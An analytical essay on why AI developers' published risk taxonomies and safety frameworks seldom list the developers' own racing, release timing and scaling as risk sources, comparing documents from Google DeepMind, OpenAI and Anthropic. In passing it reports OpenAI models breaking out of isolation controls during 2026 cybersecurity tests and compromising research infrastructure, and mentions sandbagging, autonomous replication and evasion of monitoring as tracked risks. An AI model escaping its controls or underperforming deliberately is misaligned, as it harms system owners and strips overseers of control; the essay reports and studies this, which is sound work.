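# Why AI developers' risk taxonomies seldom list the developers' own competitive conduct

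## What is a risk taxonomy, and where could a developer's own conduct appear in it?

A risk taxonomy is a published classification of the possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI), usually by cause. Governments, academics and companies all write them, including the developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers say openly that their products could cause severe harm, and they publish lists of the ways it might happen. These lists include malicious users, models that act against their makers' intentions and societies that cannot adapt in time, but they seldom include the developers themselves hurrying to keep up with one another.

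The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments, describes four connected parts of risk management: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. Taxonomies belong to the first part, where they give a company a checklist to start from. If a risk is not on the checklist, probably nobody has the job of measuring it.

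What a taxonomy can include also depends on its purpose. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Google DeepMind's taxonomy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), groups risks by the countermeasures that would work against them. An author who sorts this way has a reason to set aside any risk for which engineers have no countermeasure, however dangerous it may be.

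### Harms and risk sources

A harm is a bad event, such as an epidemic or a power cut. A risk source is a person, system, decision or condition that makes the harm more likely, and one harm can have several. For example, a hacker might cause a power cut by using an AI system to attack the grid. This is misuse, in which a user deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm. Or the AI system running the grid might cut the power knowing that its developer would not want this, which Google DeepMind calls misalignment. The system might also cause a power cut by mistake. In an example from Shah and colleagues, it overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

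Now suppose the developer released the system two months before finishing its tests, because a rival was about to launch. The early release is another, earlier cause of the same power cut, and it could apply in any of the three stories.

A taxonomy that sorts harms by cause already lists sources of risk. Shah and colleagues all but say so when they name a "key driver of risk" for each of their areas, such as an adversarial user for misuse and an adversarial AI for misalignment. Competition therefore can't be left out merely because it is not itself a harm, since the same is true of hackers. It is still an open question how far back along the chain of causes the list should go.

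### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, raised that question about the field as a whole. Most writers at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then concentrate on the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on access and punishment for culprits. Their counterexample is the European railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent but contested account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and simultaneously, which helped bring on a war that many of them saw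 as defensive.

They therefore proposed a third, structural perspective. The three differ in whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. With misuse, it is the malicious individual's, and with an accident, it is that of an engineer who should have been more careful or more competent. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing the behaviour of any one of them would leave the risk about the same.

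AI can change the setting in which people make decisions, for instance by making missile submarines easier to track and so giving nuclear states a reason to strike early. The setting can also change how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

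The crash is hard to label. It looks like an accident, but the reason for the disabled brake looks structural. Yet the victim would probably have lived if this one company had left the brake on, so on a strict reading the harm fails the structural test. The structural label fits better if we look at the whole industry and ask whether another firm under the same pressure would have taken a similar shortcut on safety. A developer's haste is both its own choice and a response to pressure that no company controls, so it has no obvious place in a taxonomy built from these three labels.

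The labels also affect who gets blamed, though people disagree about how. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), argued that "accident" absolves the people who build and deploy the technology, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger thought that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, and preferred the label "structural". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's taxonomy, replied that the connotations are the reverse. Shah's example was the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point. The choice of label matters for developers in particular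 because classifying their haste as a structural risk includes it in the taxonomy but may also excuse them.

### Racing, release timing and scaling

Competitive conduct means a developer's own choices about racing its rivals, when to release a model and how fast to scale.

A developer is racing when it moves faster than it would choose to if it had no rivals. Nobody can observe the pace it would have chosen alone, so the best evidence is often what the company says about itself. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing the technology down, if that were possible, "would likely be a good thing", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But the company would slow or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80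 percent of its merged code*. Anthropic's reason was that a halt by one company would only change who leads. A company that thinks a slower pace would be better but keeps its own pace because of its rivals is racing by this definition, whether or not its reasons are good.

Release timing is a developer's decision about when to let outsiders use a model, and it is competitive conduct even when the developer holds a model back. For example, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

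Scaling is building more capable models by using more computing power, data and money. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Scaling and release are separate decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal system, "Model 2", which it had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One analyst complained to Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic made no commitment to pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be first to artificial general intelligence. Whether or not the complaint is fair to Anthropic, it shows that a developer could keep a promise about releases and still continue scaling.

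### Why two careful developers might both speed up

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or fast. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. They end up with 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does better by acting one way, though all would do better if all acted otherwise.

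*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, sets out the general case, using letters for the payoffs and a probability for trust. To apply its method to these numbers, let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and being fast is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Being fast is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*, even when A fully trusts B to be careful, because A can then safely overtake B.

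Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose liability law or regulation cuts the reward for being the only fast developer from 4 to 2.5. Speed is now worth 2 + 0.5*p*, and care is the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds, so two companies with enough confidence in each other can both be careful. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not all keep lowering their safety standards to compete. Regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of failure.

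The table assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. The table also leaves out that real companies choose among degrees of care, may neglect safety without having decided to, and interact repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier. Formal race models relax some of these simplifications. A collective action problem between companies can also benefit others, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. In a race on safety, however, people who neither build nor buy the systems bear part of the risk.

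### Where developers write about risk

Developers write about risk in several kinds of document, and a statement can carry more weight in one than in another. A public taxonomy such as Google DeepMind's explains how a company's researchers think about danger. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first issued in September 2023 and at version 3.4 by July 2026. In it, the company cites a collective action problem among developers as the reason for the policy's latest redesign.

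The table depends on two terms used in such policies. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a world in which rivals' models already exist. A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards according to what rivals do.

System cards are narrower. They describe how a developer trained and tested a particular model or system, and are usually released with it. In a risk report, which is published periodically, a developer assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the unreleased Model 2.

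Executives' essays are the freest form. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on the decisions of its builders and the societies that govern them. This plainly identifies developers as a source of risk. But an essay sets no test that a model must pass, and outsiders cannot audit a company against it as they can against a policy. Anthropic, for example, plans a third-party review of its compliance with its policy's main procedures about once a year.

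### Four questions to ask of any document

Since a passing remark and a binding rule both count as "mentioning" competition, it helps to ask four things.

1. Does the developer name its own conduct as a source of risk, as opposed to competition in general or the behaviour of rivals?
2. Does it make that conduct a category, with an entry of its own beside misuse and misalignment?
3. Does it assess the conduct, by estimating how much its racing, releases or scaling add to the danger?
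4. Does it tie the conduct to an action, such as a delay, a limit or a decision that a named person must take?

The first two questions concern identification, the third concerns analysis, and the fourth concerns mitigation and governance. If Uber had published a risk document in 2017, an entry for "vision system fails to detect a pedestrian" would have got a no on all four. An admission that engineers under pressure might weaken the brakes would have got a yes on the first question, a separate heading for such decisions a yes on the second, and an estimate of the extra collisions a yes on the third. A rule against switching off the emergency brake without approval from outside the unit would have got a yes on the fourth. Only that rule would have made the cars safer, and Uber could have adopted it without writing any of the rest.

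## What do developers' risk documents say about their own racing, releases and scaling?

Developers mention competition fairly often, but they seldom list it among the risks of advanced AI. Warnings about a race tend to appear in an introduction or a statement of principles, while the risk categories concern users, models and society. The clearest exceptions come from OpenAI in August and September 2026, and they concern scaling more than rivals.

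### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues are concerned with severe harm, meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the danger into four areas and show a driver for each in a diagram.

| Area | What happens | Key driver of risk |
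|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | "Incentives, culture, etc." |

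The full definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes mention the developer only as the party whose intentions someone or something thwarts. A company that rushes a release is acting on its own intentions. Its haste may make any of these harms more likely, but it can't meet any of the three definitions. Racing therefore has to count as a structural risk or be left off the list.

Shah and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk and extend the test to machines. A harm counts as structural only if neither changing one person's behaviour nor correcting one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented it. A race between laboratories would seem to qualify, and "Incentives, culture, etc." fairly describes what drives one. But their fuller account also requires the cause to last long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. An industry-wide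 race that lasts for years meets this condition, but a single launch two months early hardly does. Part of the trouble with racing is that it reduces the time anyone has to respond.

The paper's examples of structural risk are all about how AI affects the people and societies that use it, and none is about companies racing to build it. The examples include artificial companions that distract people from real relationships, a gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to machines, and attacks that are easier to deny.

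Shah and colleagues mention competitive pressure when they discuss mistakes by AI systems. They think severe harm from such mistakes is more plausible in military applications, because competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy a system despite the risks. The same reasoning would apply to a company with a product to launch, but they do not extend it to companies.

Google DeepMind is more direct in the paper's opening pages, where it calls for agreement on standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures". If one incautious developer races ahead, it says, restraint by the others may not accomplish very much. It then leaves these governance questions outside the paper's scope, along with all structural risks, which it thinks often require new norms or institutions. The incautious developer in this example is another company, and Google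 DeepMind is presumably among those showing restraint.

The paper is about technical safety, and it calls governance at least as important. It also describes its four areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, so the omission of racing does not mean the paper denies that racing is dangerous.

Google DeepMind's treatment of speed is more revealing than the missing entry. The company treats the pace of AI progress as a forecast to plan around, although it is one of the few organisations whose decisions help determine that pace. It finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and that AI systems which automate research could then leave people very little time to notice problems and react. It therefore concludes that developers need safety measures they can apply quickly, and that AI may have to take on more of the safety work. It also avoids relying on any limit to how fast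 AI progresses in calendar time.

The company's shorter account for the public, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), leaves out even the warning. It lists the same four areas, with "accidents" in place of "mistakes". It recommends a coordinated international approach to governance but does not mention competition between developers as a reason for it.

### OpenAI's pledge to stop competing

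OpenAI acknowledged its own part in a possible race much earlier. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

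OpenAI's Charter contains no list of risks, so racing could hardly be a category in it, and OpenAI did not estimate how much danger its own competing might add. But OpenAI did well to name a race that it would be part of and to link that race to an action it would take.

The pledge still has gaps. It applies only when somebody else is about to win, so it doesn't limit OpenAI while OpenAI leads. OpenAI also judges which rivals are value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company near the end of a race has a strong incentive to decide that its closest rival doesn't qualify. The trigger depends on a forecast about AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People could disagree in good faith, and for a long time, about whether such a system was two years away.

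The Charter's next section, "Technical leadership", raises a further difficulty. OpenAI argued there that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's impact effectively, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that believes this always has a reason to keep up with its rivals, and honoring the pledge would mean setting that reason aside when it matters most.

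The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. By then the company's chief executive had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not repeat the pledge. Its five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The passage closest to the old clause is under resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. This implies that OpenAI would sometimes wait, but Altman does not say what would make it wait, or commit it to stepping aside for a rival.

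Altman counts companies among the dangers, since a small handful of them could hold power by controlling superintelligence. But he presents scaling as a benefit. He writes that OpenAI's purchases of huge amounts of computing power, while its revenue is relatively small, look "weird" but follow from its belief in universal prosperity.

### Three kinds of failure

OpenAI usually mentions racing outside its lists of risks. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement of strategy, lists the serious risks of AGI as misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption, and separately cites the Charter's clause about not racing.

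OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 web page, divides failures in nearly the same way. Human misuse means applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, with examples including censorship, surveillance and scams. Misaligned AI means behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. This category is broader than Google DeepMind's because the AI need not know that its behaviour is unwanted. Societal disruption includes social tension, inequality and shifts in dominant values.

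OpenAI could have listed racing between developers under disruption, which it attributes to rapid change. It writes that "AI will bring rapid change", which suggests that the speed comes from the technology and not from the companies that build it. The only contest it describes is between states, where authoritarian regimes could pull ahead of democratic ones if they harness AGI more effectively. A reader who takes that danger seriously will probably want developers in democracies to hurry.

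On the page, OpenAI presents release timing as a safety measure. It says it once thought of AGI as a sudden event, which meant treating each new system with great caution, and it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where each release teaches the company and society about the next. It concludes that, on this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

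People may cope better with several small steps than with one large jump after years of secrecy, which is a good reason to release in steps. But it does not tell a developer how quickly to take them. If the purpose of a release is to learn from it, a developer that launches its next model early because a rival is about to launch cuts that learning short. OpenAI says it might make exceptions if a model's risks became unacceptable, by limiting the model to trusted users or releasing technologies the AI developed instead of the AI itself. It does not discuss how competition might affect that decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that OpenAI left out hazards it once acknowledged, and urges the leading companies to stop racing.

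### What the safety frameworks measure

A safety framework commits a company to more than a web page about its thinking does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold that carry commitments.

When OpenAI announced the second version of its framework, it added research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and autonomous replication. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, to deal with it through rules on use and investigations of misuse. All of the entries added or removed are things a model might be able to do. Engineers can test a model for abilities such as finding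 flaws in software, but those tests will not show whether its developer is in a hurry.

Of OpenAI's risk categories, self-improvement comes closest to covering the developer's own conduct. A model that could carry out AI research would speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI treats that acceleration as a hazard. The category does not cover acceleration that a company achieves by hiring researchers and buying chips.

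OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. It is meant to meet legal requirements, mainly those of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It did not replace the earlier policy, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework defines systemic risk broadly, as any material risk of severe harm that the company can foresee from the "development", storage, use or deployment of its most advanced models. This includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

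The word "development" could let in a decision to scale too fast. The four categories under the definition are narrower:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- harmful manipulation, such as election interference;
- loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. At the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect its attempts to evade control. The tiers rate the model but not how quickly OpenAI moved from one tier to the next.

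Yet this framework does restrain releases. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures have reduced it enough. The answer to the fourth question is therefore a partial yes, even though the framework's list of risks has no entry for competition. A limit based on capability will also slow a company that is racing, provided the company keeps to the limit when rivals do not. Some frameworks contain clauses about competitors that leave open whether the company would do so.

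Other developers' frameworks are similar. Shah and colleagues write that under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company evaluates whether a model could cause harm and, if so, adds security and deployment safeguards. The September 2025 version covers misuse, models that could accelerate AI research, and misalignment. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on malicious use and loss of control. These categories all describe what a person might do with a model or what a model might do by itself.

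### OpenAI slows its own scaling

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its ideas about risk to its own research. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models broke out of the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

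OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers carried out smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. It said it slowed down because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

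On scaling, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. A model can now do harm before any customer has used it, so the decision to train it is itself a source of risk. OpenAI tied that decision to an actual delay. But it did not discuss rivals in the announcement or explain whether competition had helped cause the situation or made the pause harder to order.

OpenAI also announced that it would need an approach extending beyond the current *Preparedness Framework*, but it kept using the framework in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on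 a framework to codify the practice at the time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to external deployment.

The change of timing matters for competitive conduct because a check before training continues applies directly to scaling. A company that first checks for danger shortly before launch can scale as fast as it likes and deal with the consequences afterwards. However, OpenAI's September proposals were initial guidelines, and they still mostly address hazards from a misbehaving model.

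The most candid statement about racing came in the same month from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a claim that covers OpenAI. Pachocki called racing forward at all costs absurd once one grasps the stakes, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

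Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's reasons for continuing to around 2017, when it concluded that it could stay at the frontier, and so influence the effects of AGI, only by obtaining far more computing power than it had planned. For the same reason, it now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Pachocki stresses that this does not mean the research community ought to accelerate greatly, especially in the short term. He is thus describing the collective action problem of the two careful developers from the position of one of them, since OpenAI follows a course to keep its place that he does not recommend to everyone.

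Rivalry is only part of the answer. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. A developer with no commercial rivals might still accept this argument if it expected criminals or hostile governments to have dangerous AI. But Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

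In the essay, Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but does not specify a threshold. The firmer proposals are for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Similarly, in one policy paper, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slowing the advance of capabilities. OpenAI's paper on democratic governance describes "pacing the frontier" as a task for laboratories acting together and for governments that change the laboratories' incentives.

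### Anthropic on races and on power

In its *Core Views on AI Safety* of March 2023, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races that could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems. The warning includes companies among the racers, though in general terms.

Its chief executive's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), at first seems a stronger admission. It describes five risks to civilisation. The first three are AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals, misuse by small actors (such as people who want to make biological weapons), and misuse by large actors, which might lead to AI-assisted totalitarian rule. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei writes after a passage on authoritarian governments that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

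This is unusual for the head of an AI company to write, and it puts developers inside the taxonomy. But Amodei includes them because of their power. AI companies control large data centres, train the most advanced models and know best how to use them, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. In the example Axios quotes, a company uses its products to brainwash its customers. Amodei concludes that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

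A company could pose one of these dangers without the other. A developer with no rivals might take years over every release and still gain alarming influence, while another might seek no power over anyone but release an unsafe model for fear of losing customers. The remedies also differ. Outside scrutiny of what a company tells its users would do little to prevent rushed testing, and a rule that slowed every developer equally would leave the largest as powerful as before. The two dangers do reinforce each other, since the prospect of great power is one reason to race.

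The essay also discusses racing, as an obstacle to restraint. Quartz reads Amodei as arguing that the prize is so attractive, and its strategic value so obvious, that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, it applies to Anthropic too. But the passage that makes AI companies a tier of risk is about what they might do with their power, and it would still apply if they had all agreed to go slowly.

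### Where the claim of absence holds

The table gives the answers to the four questions for each of the main documents. A "no" under "category" means that the document does not list racing, release timing or scaling as a separate category alongside misuse and misalignment.

| Document | Own conduct named as a source of risk? | Category? | Assessment? | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Racing | No | No | Pledge to stop competing |
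| Four areas of Shah and colleagues | Only competition in general | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's three kinds of failure | No | No | No | Possible limits on release |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not in its tracked categories | No | Of models' capabilities | Safeguards at set thresholds |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | "Development", in the definition of risk | No | Of models' capabilities | No release above acceptable risk |
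| Amodei's January essay | Companies' power | Companies, for their power | No | Call for scrutiny |
| Altman's principles | Companies' power | No | No | Joint work before proceeding, with no trigger |
| OpenAI's August announcement | Scaling | No | No | Training paused or held back |
| Pachocki's essay | Scaling and racing | No | A judgement, without an estimate | Promise to withhold scaling, with no threshold |

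Developers leave their own competitive conduct out of their risk categories, but they have mentioned the subject. OpenAI described a dangerous race in 2018, and its chief scientist did so again in 2026.

Developers have mostly not combined an admission about the risks of racing or scaling with a checkable limit on their own conduct. Their safety frameworks contain thresholds that an auditor could check, but these apply to models. The essays mention racing or scaling, but nobody could show that OpenAI had failed to withhold scaling "as needed". The Charter warns about racing and makes a promise that depends on OpenAI's opinion of its rivals. The August announcement combines a warning about scaling with a real delay, but only for one company on one occasion.

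Assessment is the rarest of the four. A developer can call a race dangerous in one sentence, but to estimate how much its own launches speed up the race, it needs evidence about what its competitors would have done anyway. OpenAI attempted something like this in its GPT-4 system card, and Anthropic has done so in its risk reports.

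## How have developers assessed their own effect on the pace of AI?

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card that listed "Acceleration" as a safety challenge, alongside more familiar ones such as privacy and cybersecurity. The company feared that its own launch would encourage racing and so lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten the time until more powerful AI arrived. OpenAI did not later make this kind of acceleration a tracked category in its *Preparedness Framework*.

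### Forecasting the effect of a launch

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changing the timing, publicity or sales method of GPT-4's launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

Comparing forecasts was a sensible method because nobody can observe what rivals would have done without the launch. For example, if forecasters expect a rival to release a comparable model in ten months if OpenAI launches now, and in thirteen months if OpenAI waits, they expect launching now to bring the rival's model forward by three months. OpenAI published no such figures and did not name its indicators, so readers know that the forecasters thought a delay would slow the industry, but not by how much.

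OpenAI acted on the worry to some extent. It spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch (eight, in another version of the card), and cited acceleration risk as one of the reasons. But it did not wait the further six months. It had also concluded from recent launches that quiet publicity achieves little when a model has new abilities that anyone can easily try. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which became famous within weeks of its release in November 2022.

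The forecasts did not oblige OpenAI to delay. They covered one drawback of launching, and OpenAI believed that releases also had benefits, including what society learns from them. It also called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental. Still, OpenAI had asked a precise question about its own conduct, and the answer favoured waiting. It did not explain in the card why other considerations outweighed that answer.

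### Anthropic on speeding up its rivals

Anthropic returned to the subject in its February 2026 risk report, the first under the current version of its policy. In most of the report, Anthropic rates the risk from four threats as low or very low: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also concedes that it may contribute to global risk by helping other developers build powerful models sooner. This passage, headed "Acceleration dynamics", comes near the end and runs to little more than a page.

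Anthropic describes several ways it could speed up AI development. Rivals might distil its models by training their own on Claude's outputs, which violates Anthropic's terms of service. They might also benefit from leaks, or learn how to improve their systems by studying Anthropic's. Its commercial success might attract investment to the whole industry, and its advance orders for computing power might lead suppliers to build more. Anthropic can try to stop copying and leaks, and it hopes to make progress on distillation. It proposes nothing about investment or computing power, where it would speed up development by succeeding as a business.

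Anthropic argues in a footnote that accelerating AI progress could either increase or reduce risk. It says acceleration gives researchers less time to improve safeguards and to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and gives the wider world less time to adapt and regulate. But acceleration might reduce risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also reduce risk if highly advanced AI arrives while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals, or before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that later progress is even faster.

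The argument about democracies fits badly with the rest of the passage. Acceleration preserves a lead only if it helps the leaders at least as much as the followers, and distillation, leaks and imitation mostly help followers. If a developer in an authoritarian state can copy much of what Anthropic builds, Anthropic's faster progress may speed up that developer too. The argument about hardware is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic has just said its orders may increase the supply of computing power.

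Anthropic calls these effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and describes them as meaningful caveats to its findings of low risk. It does not estimate their size or overall direction. The disclosure is honest, but the way Anthropic measures everything else makes the caveat larger than it may seem.

For each threat, Anthropic considers the marginal risk of its systems, meaning the risk they add to that from other developers' systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals' systems pose 5 units of risk and Anthropic's add 1. If Anthropic's success speeds up its rivals and raises their figure to 7, its marginal risk is still 1, although total risk is 3 units higher than it would have been without Anthropic. The company also considers an "absolute" risk, the level the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. But the acceleration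 passage is about rivals with similar models and weaker safeguards, which the absolute measure excludes by assumption. Both measures can therefore be low even when acceleration causes most of the harm.

### Setting the benefits against acceleration

Anthropic devotes more than three pages to the benefits of its position at the frontier. It hopes to put extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, to make safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy, and to inform governments and the public about what AI can do. It cites its discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used its connectors for research tools in the previous 28 days. It also lists Petri, a free tool for auditing models, and its support for California's transparency law.

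Anthropic concludes that continuing to develop and deploy AI has so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It argues briefly that direct risks are low and that staying at the frontier keeps it in a position to do good, and it calls acceleration a difficult caveat that it will keep assessing. In the executive summary, Anthropic repeats the conclusion without the caveat.

Weighing harms against benefits requires some way to compare them. Anthropic does not put a value on either, so its conclusion is compatible with any amount of acceleration. It may be unreasonable to ask for a precise figure, but a rough range would help, as would a statement of how much acceleration would change the conclusion.

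Anthropic also treats its influence on other companies unevenly. It credits itself with methods that others now use, and hopes they will adopt more of them. When its influence speeds others up, it describes how this happens only in general terms and gives no examples. Proving that Anthropic's safety work changed a rival's practice is no easier than proving that its revenue changed an investor's mind.

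Anthropic could reply that other companies would build advanced AI at nearly the same speed without it. That may well be true, in which case Anthropic speeds up AI only slightly. But the same reasoning must apply to the benefits, since another company's model might have helped many of the same scientists. Anthropic says it counts only the difference it makes beyond the industry as a whole, but a total number of users does not show that difference. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a separate annual account of its progress, has the same problem. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, cites more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude, but that total does not show how many they would have found with a competitor's model.

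The February report was the first of its kind, so there were no earlier decisions to review. Anthropic expected the discussion of benefits to matter more "if and when risks rise".

### Anthropic's own speed

By August, according to Axios, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its risk report again included a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic did not broadly slow its development.

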